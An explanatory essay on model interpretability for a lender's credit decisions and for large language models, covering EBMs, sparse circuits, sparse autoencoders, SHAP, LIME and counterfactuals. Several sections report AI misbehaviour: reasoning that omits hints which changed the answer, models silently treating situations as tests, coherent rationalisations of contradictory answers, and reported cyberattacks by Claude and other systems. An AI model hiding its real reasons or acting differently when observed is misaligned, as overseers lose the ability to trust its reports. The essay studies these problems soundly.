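| TALENT | 181 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

Averaged over all 386 tests, the EBM was 1.1 percentage points behind CatBoost and 3.5 points behind TabICLv2. The gap to boosted trees was close to zero on two of the four collections, but the gap to the foundation model was at least 1.4 points on all four.

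The differences were larger for numerical outcomes. On 119 datasets, the EBM's average error was 12 percent higher than CatBoost's and 25 percent higher than TabICLv2's.

Logistic regression did much worse than the EBM on every collection. Someone who took it as the standard interpretable model would conclude that interpretable models score at least six percentage points below CatBoost on most of these collections. Rudin made a similar complaint about Breiman, that a gap can look large because the interpretable model is weak.

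Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training records for each dataset. Our lender receives 10,000 applications a year and could train on several years of loans. The results don't show whether a foundation model would keep its lead with that much data.

TICL³ itself came within 1.1 percentage points of TabICLv2 on average and beat CatBoost. That closes most of the accuracy gap only if TICL³ counts as interpretable, which is debatable because nobody can follow how the foundation model helps to choose each applicant's formula. A lender that wants a single set of curves to show an auditor still has to accept the larger gap.

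CatBoost was 2.4 points behind TabICLv2 on average. If the lender's 500 boosted trees perform like CatBoost, the lender has a model that nobody can follow and that may no longer be the most accurate available.

### What a gap costs a lender

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) advises developers to choose a complex model over a simple one only if the improvement is "significant and relevant". It cites work by Hand showing that simple models often achieve more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether the additional predictive power is worth having depends on how serious the mistakes are.

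Suppose the lender approves 8,000 of its 10,000 applicants, whichever model it uses. The figures below are invented.

| Applicants | 500 trees | Points table |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repay | 7,600 | 7,576 |
| Approved and default | 400 | 424 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 300 | 276 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 1,700 | 1,724 |

With the points table, the lender approves 24 more applicants a year who default and rejects 24 more who would have repaid. If each default costs 5,000 dollars and each of those rejections loses 500 dollars of profit, the lender loses 120,000 dollars a year on the defaults and 12,000 on the rejections, for a total of 132,000.

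The trees get 79.0 percent of applicants right and the table 78.5 percent, which means the table makes 48 more mistakes. The lender can't work out what this gap would cost without knowing which mistakes make it up, because accuracy counts all mistakes equally, while a default costs this lender ten times as much as a lost customer. The 48 extra mistakes would cost 24,000 dollars if they were all refusals of good customers and 240,000 dollars if they were all defaults.

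The lender should also consider how uncertain the figure of 24 extra defaults is. Suppose the models disagree about 1,000 people. The table alone would approve 500 of them, of whom 62 default, and the trees alone would approve the other 500, of whom 38 default. With numbers this small, chance could easily account for much of the difference. A rough 95 percent range for the true gap is about 5 to 43 extra defaults, or 30,000 to 235,000 dollars a year. In practice the range would be wider, because the lender usually doesn't learn what happened to people it refused.

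The lender should decide before the test how much money the trees must save to justify their use, so that nobody can set the amount afterwards to suit a favourite model. It should at least cover the extra cost of producing and checking explanations for the trees.

The answer often depends on the size of the business. A lender with 1,000 applications a year and the same error rates would lose 13,200 dollars by using the points table, which might not pay for one outside review of the trees' explanations. A bank with a million applications would lose 13.2 million dollars, enough to fund a department to check those explanations.

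## Can developers of large language models make the same promise?

No developer can yet give the exact reasons for what a large language model writes, as a lender can by adding up the points behind a score of 13. Researchers have tried building language models that people can follow, examining the inner workings of finished models, and asking models for their reasons. The most exact explanations so far come from small models that need at least 100 times the usual computing power.

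### Why points and curves don't work for text

Suppose the lender invites refused applicants to explain their circumstances in writing and has a language model recommend which cases to reopen. The woman with 13 points writes, "My husband handled our bills, and after he died I was late with one payment."

A points table needs inputs that mean the same thing in every row. In this sentence, "late" means both overdue and dead, and only the first meaning concerns her credit. The lender could draw a curve that assigns points by how often "late" appears in a letter, but she would then lose points for her bereavement.

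A language model deals with this by letting earlier words change how it processes later ones. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Most current models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers for "husband" reflect the "late" before it. Another step runs each token's numbers through thousands of small units called neurons. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

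Nobody writes the rules that a large language model follows. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei quotes his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Someone who read one weight a second would need about 250 years to get through a model with 8 billion of them. They would learn little, because a weight has no single function. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that the same weight can take part in many circuits (groups of connected parts that carry out a task) and contribute differently to each.

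Amodei cites mortgage assessment as work where this opacity is a legal obstacle. A lender that can't tell whether "late husband" counted against an applicant can't be sure the reasons it must give her are accurate.

### Removing most of the connections

One solution is to train a network with so few connections that a person can trace them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. A neuron with few connections is less able to mix unrelated concepts or share one concept with many other neurons.

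The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. For each task, the researchers used a program to search for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when everything else in the model was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

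The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections, and works like this:

1. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. When the text is about to end, an attention step uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's value from there.
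3. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

This explanation is about as complete as that of a points table, though it covers only one small behaviour. Gao and colleagues also checked that the model depends on the circuit. When they disabled the circuit's few parts and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task collapsed.

Another circuit led the researchers to a model error they hadn't known about. The circuit suggested that the model calculated how deeply it was inside nested lists by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new error is much better evidence for an explanation than sounding plausible.

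Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. If an ordinary model cost $1 million to train, its sparse equivalent would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Producing the explanations also takes staff time. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had picked because they looked simple.

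They don't expect anyone to build the most capable models this way, and they have struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of surviving weights. The tradeoff between ability and readability isn't fixed, however. When they made a model larger but kept the same number of surviving weights, it became both more capable and more readable.

A less demanding way to use the idea is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small translators between their layers. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became far more likely to write a single quote. The same procedure had a weaker effect on a second task.

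*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* applies the approach to single weights. It finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models. This makes sparse models good for studying how networks compute, but it doesn't make them cheaper.

### A layer of named concepts

A less drastic design extends the concept bottleneck from images to text. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that computes its answer as a weighted sum of concept scores. For the woman's letter, the concepts might include "bereavement" and "lost job". The paper reports that the model sorts texts into categories as accurately as a black-box model.

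This design suits sorting, because a limited list of concepts can cover most of what matters. But the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a strict bottleneck often reduces accuracy. The CB-LLM method in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* can avoid this by adding a second path for unnamed information. Training pushes the named concepts out of this path so that they can't influence the answer unseen. But nobody can read what remains there, which could be a great deal in open-ended writing.

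*Concept Layers* (2025) points out further limits of CB-LLM. CB-LLM relies on another language model to propose the concepts, works on one task at a time, and has its concept layer at the end, so the steps before that layer stay as opaque as they are for images.

The company Guide Labs has taken the approach furthest. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), it announced a general-purpose language model that lets users trace every token it generates to parts of the prompt, human-readable concepts and training data. Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports performance in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

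Models from different developers differ in much more than whether they have a concept layer, so this comparison can't show whether making a model readable reduces its ability. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also reports that ability and interpretability both improved as the company increased computing power about a thousandfold. That is encouraging, but both could improve with size even if the readable model were less capable than an ordinary one at every size.

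A commenter in a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* raised a different problem. If training rewards the model for matching its internal scores to labelled concepts, the labels could look right even if those concepts don't drive the output. This resembles leakage in image models. Guide Labs advertises the ability to turn concepts up and down, so outsiders could test for this by suppressing one concept at a time and checking whether the output changes as expected from its label.

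### Splitting a finished model into features

Most developers want explanations for models they already have. Anthropic's researchers looked in the obvious place, the individual neurons of language models, and found that most responded to what Amodei calls an "incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts. They attributed this to superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them.

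A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the model's internal activity at one token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers called x, and approximates it as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity that the autoencoder has learned, and b is a constant. Each f is the strength of that pattern at this token, and is never negative. There may be millions of patterns, but nearly all the strengths should be zero. In the standard version, training therefore minimises

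(reconstruction error)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The second term works like the penalty for extra rows in a points table, and the developer sets its weight, λ. Language model researchers call the patterns features. To name a feature, they collect the passages where it is strongest and ask a person, or more often another AI model, what the passages have in common. At the word "husband" in the woman's letter, the sum might contain a strong feature for bereavement and a weaker one for marriage.

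Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. One stood for "genres of music that express discontent". Researchers can also change a feature's strength. When they turned up the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. They could also follow some answers step by step by linking features into circuits. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin.

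The reconstruction is never perfect. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers replaced the activity in one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature autoencoder. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

This loss measures how much of the computation the features leave out. Users don't suffer it, because the original model still writes their answers. But if the lender explained a recommendation in terms of features, it would be explaining a noticeably weaker model than the one that made the recommendation. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the 30 million features could be a small fraction of the total.

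Gao and colleagues list other problems with circuits made of features. One earlier method needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. Another worked on commercial models but couldn't fully explain why the attention steps copied information from one place rather than another.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Some researchers now doubt that the mixing was ever as bad as it looked. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, that the field misread its early evidence, some of which he helped produce. From a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job when their positive and negative responses are counted separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only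 about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Part of the difference comes from what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who watched the neuron develop would see a single idea that had grown, even though the final examples would seem unrelated on their own. He accepts that the 90 percent figure depends on what one counts as a single job, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

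*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer evidence from a related model. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only that description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted a simulation based on its description, they repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.

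These results are strong for a method that needs no second network to approximate the first. But telling a relevant passage from random text is easier than telling it from a similar one, and 73 percent leaves a fair amount unexplained for each neuron. Explaining one recommendation to the lender would involve a great many neurons acting together. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether these methods work on their unpublished models, but expects that at least some of the methods do.

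### Translating activity into sentences

Another method produces a description directly, without identifying parts first. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model at Anthropic. One learns to turn a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other learns to recover the numbers from that description. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals.

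Training indirectly rewards the first copy for being informative, because the numbers are harder to recover from a description that leaves out something important. But a false detail goes unpenalized if it doesn't spoil the reconstruction, and the two copies could in principle come to use words in ways that only they decode correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, but find that the descriptions grow more informative as it proceeds.

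They used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although its written output didn't mention this. They confirmed such findings with independent methods, which is the right way to use these descriptions. The lender would need similar checks before putting one in a letter to the woman.

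### Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. A model that recommends rejecting the woman's appeal will give fluent reasons on request, in only a few extra sentences. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a record of how they reached the conclusion.

When a user asks a language model how it reached an answer, the model generates more text, which may not match the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

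Researchers test the reasoning a model writes before its answer by changing the question. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another Anthropic team gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed the answer, the team checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

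For the lender, the equivalent would be a note in the file saying that the branch manager wants the appeal rejected. The model might change its recommendation because of the note and then write a sensible explanation about card balances. A letter based on that explanation would give the woman false reasons.

Hints like these are a harsh test, because a model can follow one without reasoning about it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found later in 2025 that models almost always wrote down their use of a hint when it was too complicated to use without writing out their reasoning. Unfaithful reasoning also seems rarer when researchers don't plant hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) compared answers to pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models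 answered yes to both and gave coherent arguments each time. The paper puts the rate of such rationalisation at 13 percent for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

Written reasoning is therefore most informative on hard problems, where the model needs the text to work out its answer. Even there, it may be becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models need the text less, developers have less basis for presenting it as the explanation.

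### What became of Anthropic's 2027 goal

Amodei's April 2025 essay set the best-known target in this field. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the aim to a medical scan that would show, for example, whether a model tends to deceive people. His forecast was more cautious than this target. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, which would be 2030 to 2035.

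The goal is to find faults, so Anthropic could meet it without explaining an output to the person who receives it, although Amodei also said the company would try to sell interpretability to industries that need to explain their decisions. He didn't define "reliably" or "most", or name anyone who would check. Anthropic couldn't know that it had detected most of a model's problems without some estimate of how many it had missed.

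By May 2026, Anthropic described mapping internal mechanisms as its interpretability team's early work and applied research as its growing focus. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey said that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components, but now gives priority to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey says the change came mainly because Claude and other systems had misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and Anthropic needed to find out why. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had also proved difficult to produce. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this to monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

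This is a retreat from full explanation, but not from the 2027 goal as Amodei worded it. If anything, the new priorities are closer to the goal of detecting problems than the old ones were. But "by 2027" could mean the start of the year, which is weeks away, or its end. The team itself also thinks its tools are well short of detecting problems "reliably".

Google DeepMind made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Nanda also described this change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding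 what AI systems are thinking.

Two leading laboratories have thus stopped making complete explanation their main aim, while Cammarata argues that its prospects are much better than people feared. His evidence is too new to settle the matter, but it does mean that the laboratories' decisions don't prove full explanation is impossible.

### Are partial tools enough?

Nanda and colleagues argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the practical approach has already shown more promise. Their leading example is work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Lindsey's team at Anthropic turned down the internal patterns associated with that recognition to see how the model would behave without it. The team needed to find those patterns but not to understand the rest of the network.

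Amodei offers similar evidence from an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He sees progress as a matter of degree, with each advance making problems easier to find. Partial understanding can be useful, as it is in medicine, where doctors diagnose many illnesses without a complete theory of the body.

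Critics reply that a field judged by quick results will stop producing understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers will keep whatever beats a simple benchmark, whether or not it explains anything. It also argues that translations of a model's internal activity fail even as explanations, because nobody can trace which part of the activity produced a given sentence, and the translator can make things up. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs by starting from their uses, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so.

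The critics may be right about the long run, but only if there is a full explanation to find. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. If so, many more years of basic research might still not produce a full explanation.

Partial tools can support a promise to look for problems and report them, but not yet a promise to tell each person why a model produced a particular output. A tool that finds only half of a model's faults is still useful, because the developer can fix those. But an explanation that gives the woman only half of the reasons for rejecting her appeal could mislead her, because it might leave out the branch manager's note.

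For some decisions, a developer can avoid the difficulty by using the language model for only part of the task. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* describes an earlier design in which GPT-4 labelled each text with concepts and a simple formula made the prediction from the labels. Each text needed several calls to GPT-4, so the design's creators tried it on only 250 texts from each dataset. A lender with a few thousand letters a year could afford that. The model would fill in a form from the woman's letter, with entries like "bereavement: yes" and "missed payments: one", and the lender would use a points table to make the decision from the form.

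This wouldn't help a developer whose model writes code or answers open questions. It also wouldn't explain why the model had misread a letter. But if the form recorded two missed payments because the word "late" appears twice, the woman could see the mistake and have the lender correct it.

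## Can a developer explain a black-box model after the fact?

A lender that keeps its 500-tree model can give true answers to narrow questions about a refusal, such as whether lower card balances would have changed the result. But no post-hoc method turns the trees into a model that people can follow. Whether these answers fulfil a promise of explainability therefore depends on which questions the promise covers and how the lender produces the answers. With tabular data, the lender can approximate the model with a simpler one, divide the score among the inputs, or search for a similar record that the model would have approved.

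### A simple copy of the model

A surrogate is an interpretable model that imitates a black box. The lender could fit a points table to the trees' predictions, as in the 90-dataset study, but still make its decisions with the trees and use the table only to explain those decisions. It should then compare the table's predictions with the trees' on applications not used to fit the table.

Suppose the table and the trees give the same result for 95 percent of 10,000 applicants. For the other 500, the table cannot explain the decision, because it gives the opposite result. The lender can at least find these cases by running both models.

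A worse problem is that the table can give applicants the wrong reason even in the 9,500 cases where it agrees with the trees. If total card debt and the share of limits in use rise and fall together, the trees might rely on the debt and the table on the share, and the table would still match nearly every decision.

A surrogate can also hide how one input's effect depends on another, which *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* calls masking. Suppose many credit lines raise the trees' estimate of risk for young applicants and lower it for older ones. A table with a single row for credit lines may average the two effects to zero, and an auditor would then wrongly conclude that the trees ignore credit lines.

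LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates the model only for records similar to one applicant's. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, describe it as a linear surrogate. The software makes many altered copies of the woman's record and runs the trees on each one. It then fits a linear formula to the results, usually giving the most weight to the copies closest to her record, and the formula's coefficients serve as the explanation.

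The answer depends on how much the copies differ from her record. A tree's prediction changes only at its cut-offs. If none of the trees has a cut-off between 58 and 62 percent card use, copies within that range will show no effect of card use on her score. Copies that range from 20 to 100 percent may show a large effect. Each result is correct for its range, so the lender has to choose a range and disclose it. The copies are also random, so a second run can give her a different answer unless the lender makes enough of them.

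### Dividing up the score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. SHAP, the best-known software for applying them to models, treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

Take a small credit model with two inputs, income and debt. With no information about an applicant, it predicts a default risk of 10 percent. With income alone it predicts 14 percent, with debt alone 22 percent and with both 30 percent. The explanation has to divide the 20-point rise from 10 to 30, but how much each input adds depends on which comes first:

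| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 14 − 10 = 4 | 30 − 14 = 16 |
| Debt first | 30 − 22 = 8 | 22 − 10 = 12 |
| Average | 6 | 14 |

The Shapley values are the averages, 6 points for income and 14 for debt, which add up to the full 20. On its own, income would add 4 points and debt would add 12, for a total of 16. The remaining 4 points come from the combination of income and debt, and the method splits them equally. An applicant who sees only "6 and 14" can't tell that the combination mattered.

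For n inputs, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the prediction from those inputs alone. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this share is always one half.

The trees can't run without a value for debt, so a prediction "from income alone" has to be defined. One solution is to substitute other applicants' debts, one at a time, and average the predictions. The lender must decide whose debts to use, and in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, changing this comparison group changed the main reason.

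Filling gaps this way can also produce unrealistic records, such as an income of 15,000 dollars with a mortgage of 2 million. *General Pitfalls* warns that predictions for such records can mislead, because the training data contained few or no similar ones. The lender could instead draw debts only from people with similar incomes. This gives conditional Shapley values, which take more computing.

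The most widely used version for trees estimates the effect of a missing input from the number of training records that went down each branch, so it needs no comparison sample. This is fast, but Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) point out in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that it can give different explanations for equivalent decision trees. The reasons given to an applicant could then depend on how the training software happened to arrange the tree's questions.

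### A billion combinations

The Shapley formula requires a prediction for every subset of the inputs, and n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. Two inputs have four subsets, fifteen have 32,768 and thirty have 1,073,741,824.

Suppose the lender fills in missing inputs with values from 100 other applicants, and its computer makes a million predictions a second. An exact explanation for one person would take about three seconds with fifteen inputs and about 30 hours with thirty. A lender with a typical credit model of eight to fifteen inputs could use this method, but one with thirty would need a faster one.

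A program can compute exact attributions for models built from decision trees. A path through a tree of four questions involves at most four inputs, so the program can work path by path and add up the results across the trees. Wettenstein and colleagues timed the standard program for this, TreeSHAP, against their own faster version on a public dataset with 14 inputs. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) sped up the version of the calculation that fills in omitted inputs with values from a comparison sample. They tested it on 472,432 records from a fraud-detection dataset, with another 118,108 records as the sample.

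Neural networks have no comparable shortcut that works in every case. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) reports that calculating the exact values for them can take time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so most methods only estimate the values. A common one, KernelSHAP, tries a sample of the possible sets of inputs. It runs the model again for each trial, so explanations take longer when the model is slow, as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) found when moving from a small neural network to a forest of 500 trees.

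Researchers have also tried to speed up the estimates. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a model trained to produce attributions along with its predictions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model to estimate conditional Shapley values.

| Task | Slower method | Faster method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 10 shallow trees | 0.004 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
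| 1,000 people, 1,000 deep trees | 7.8 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 472,432 fraud records, 100 trees, comparison sample | 10 days (estimate) | 12 seconds |
| Tabular foundation model, average over datasets with few inputs | 610 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| Conditional Shapley values, one public dataset | 35 days | 3 days |

The rows come from different machines and data, so times can be compared only within a row. Even then, the comparison in the last row is rough, because one method's figure is processor time and the other's is elapsed time on a graphics card. The 0.06-second attributions closely matched KernelSHAP's, but KernelSHAP's are also estimates.

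Our lender would spend little on computing, because even at the slower rate for 1,000 deep trees, it could explain a year's 10,000 applications in about 80 seconds.

The fast methods for trees explain only the trees' raw total, which in a credit model is normally the log-odds of default, not the percentage risk or the decision to refuse. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that exact values are feasible to compute for tree ensembles that output a number, under certain assumptions about the data, but intractable in general for those that output a category. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves a similar result for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use, when its output is a probability. The lender can quickly divide up the woman's log-odds, but she would probably find percentage points easier to understand.

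### The nearest approval

In its strictest form, a counterfactual explanation is the record x′ that solves

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

where x is the applicant's own record. The lender has to define distance, for example by deciding whether cutting card use from 60 to 20 percent is a smaller change than closing two credit lines. It should also rule out impossible changes. The woman can't become younger or erase her late payment.

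If only card use may change, in steps of one percentage point, the search takes about 100 runs of the model. If five inputs may change and each has 100 possible values, there are 10 billion combinations. Software therefore tests only some of them, and may find a record that the model would approve without finding the nearest one.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls the nearest such record a strong counterfactual and any other a weak one. A strong counterfactual tells the woman that no smaller change would have been enough. If the lender gives her a weak one, she might pay off more debt than she needs to.

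Neither kind reveals what the trees would do with any other record. Boosted trees could approve her at 20 percent card use and refuse her at 15, perhaps because of a quirk in a few old loans. The lender can prevent this by training the trees so that predicted risk never falls as card use rises. Then approval at 20 percent guarantees approval at any lower figure, if nothing else changes.

Counterfactuals are less useful to the lender's engineers. Garouani and colleagues note that counterfactuals give end-users something to act on but don't meet the needs of model developers. If the trees wrongly penalise an applicant for something in her record, a counterfactual shows how her record would have to change, but the engineer needs to know how to change the trees.

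### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used post-hoc explanations at work. Twenty-one had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where two methods disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had made refusal more or less likely.

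Krishna and colleagues compared six feature attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on several kinds of model. Their data included COMPAS records of criminal defendants and 1,000 German loan applications. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods tended to disagree more on the loan data, which has 20 inputs compared with seven in the COMPAS data. They also disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression.

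Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless because they measure different things. Suppose risk rises steadily with card use, and an applicant's card use is exactly average. LIME will give card use a large coefficient, because changing it would change the score. The Shapley value for card use will be about zero, because card use doesn't set this applicant apart from the average. The Shapley value is closer to what a US refusal notice requires, but an applicant who wants to improve their score needs something closer to the LIME coefficient.

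Disagreement therefore doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful, but it makes the choice of method important. Krishna and colleagues also surveyed practitioners about how they resolve such conflicts. In 86 percent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. A lender that hasn't committed to one method in advance can choose whichever gives the most convenient reason. Developers can also manipulate explanations to hide a model's faults.

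*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. The lender would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, since two methods can make the same mistake.

Explanations can also change when the lender retrains its model. Suppose income and the debt-to-income ratio are closely correlated, and one training run produces trees that rely more on income while another, on the same data, produces trees that rely more on the ratio. A ranking that places one of these inputs above the other must either change between the two models or be wrong about one of them. The only alternative is to declare a tie. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove this in *The Attribution Impossibility* and report unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public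 datasets.

Their remedy is to average the attributions of at least 25 models, which reduces reversals to below 1 percent but leaves some inputs tied. This requires training all of those models, and the averaged ranking doesn't describe the particular model that refused the woman.

Caraker and colleagues argue that a refusal notice naming income as the main reason is a coin flip. This goes further than their theorem, which covers rankings for a model as a whole. A notice has to report how the model in use scored one applicant, and a different result after retraining wouldn't make it false. But the applicant may have received one reason rather than another partly by chance.

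### What attributions cannot show

Even a correct Shapley value supports fewer conclusions than people tend to draw from it. Suppose the average predicted risk is 10 percent, the woman's is 30 percent, and card use is the model's only input. The Shapley value for card use is then +20 points. This doesn't mean that slightly lower card use would reduce her predicted risk, because the value depends only on her prediction and the average. It would be +20 whether the curve was rising, falling or flat at 60 percent card use.

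Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP is. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction. It is linear if, when a model's output is the sum of a separate curve for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own curve.

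Suppose an engineer has a rule for telling from the attributions whether raising an input would raise or lower the risk. Let a be the rule's guaranteed chance of being right when the risk would rise, and b its guaranteed chance when the risk would fall. For any sufficiently flexible class of models, the theorem says that

a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves one half for each, so no rule based on the attributions can guarantee more than guessing does.

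A guarantee has to cover the worst case, so attributions might still work well on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks trained on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the record, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. The experiments didn't include boosted trees, so they are only indirect evidence about our lender's model.

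Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90 percent reliability whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten inputs, provided its output can't change too abruptly. If the woman wants to know what lower card balances would have done, the lender should run the trees with lower balances instead of inferring it from a Shapley value.

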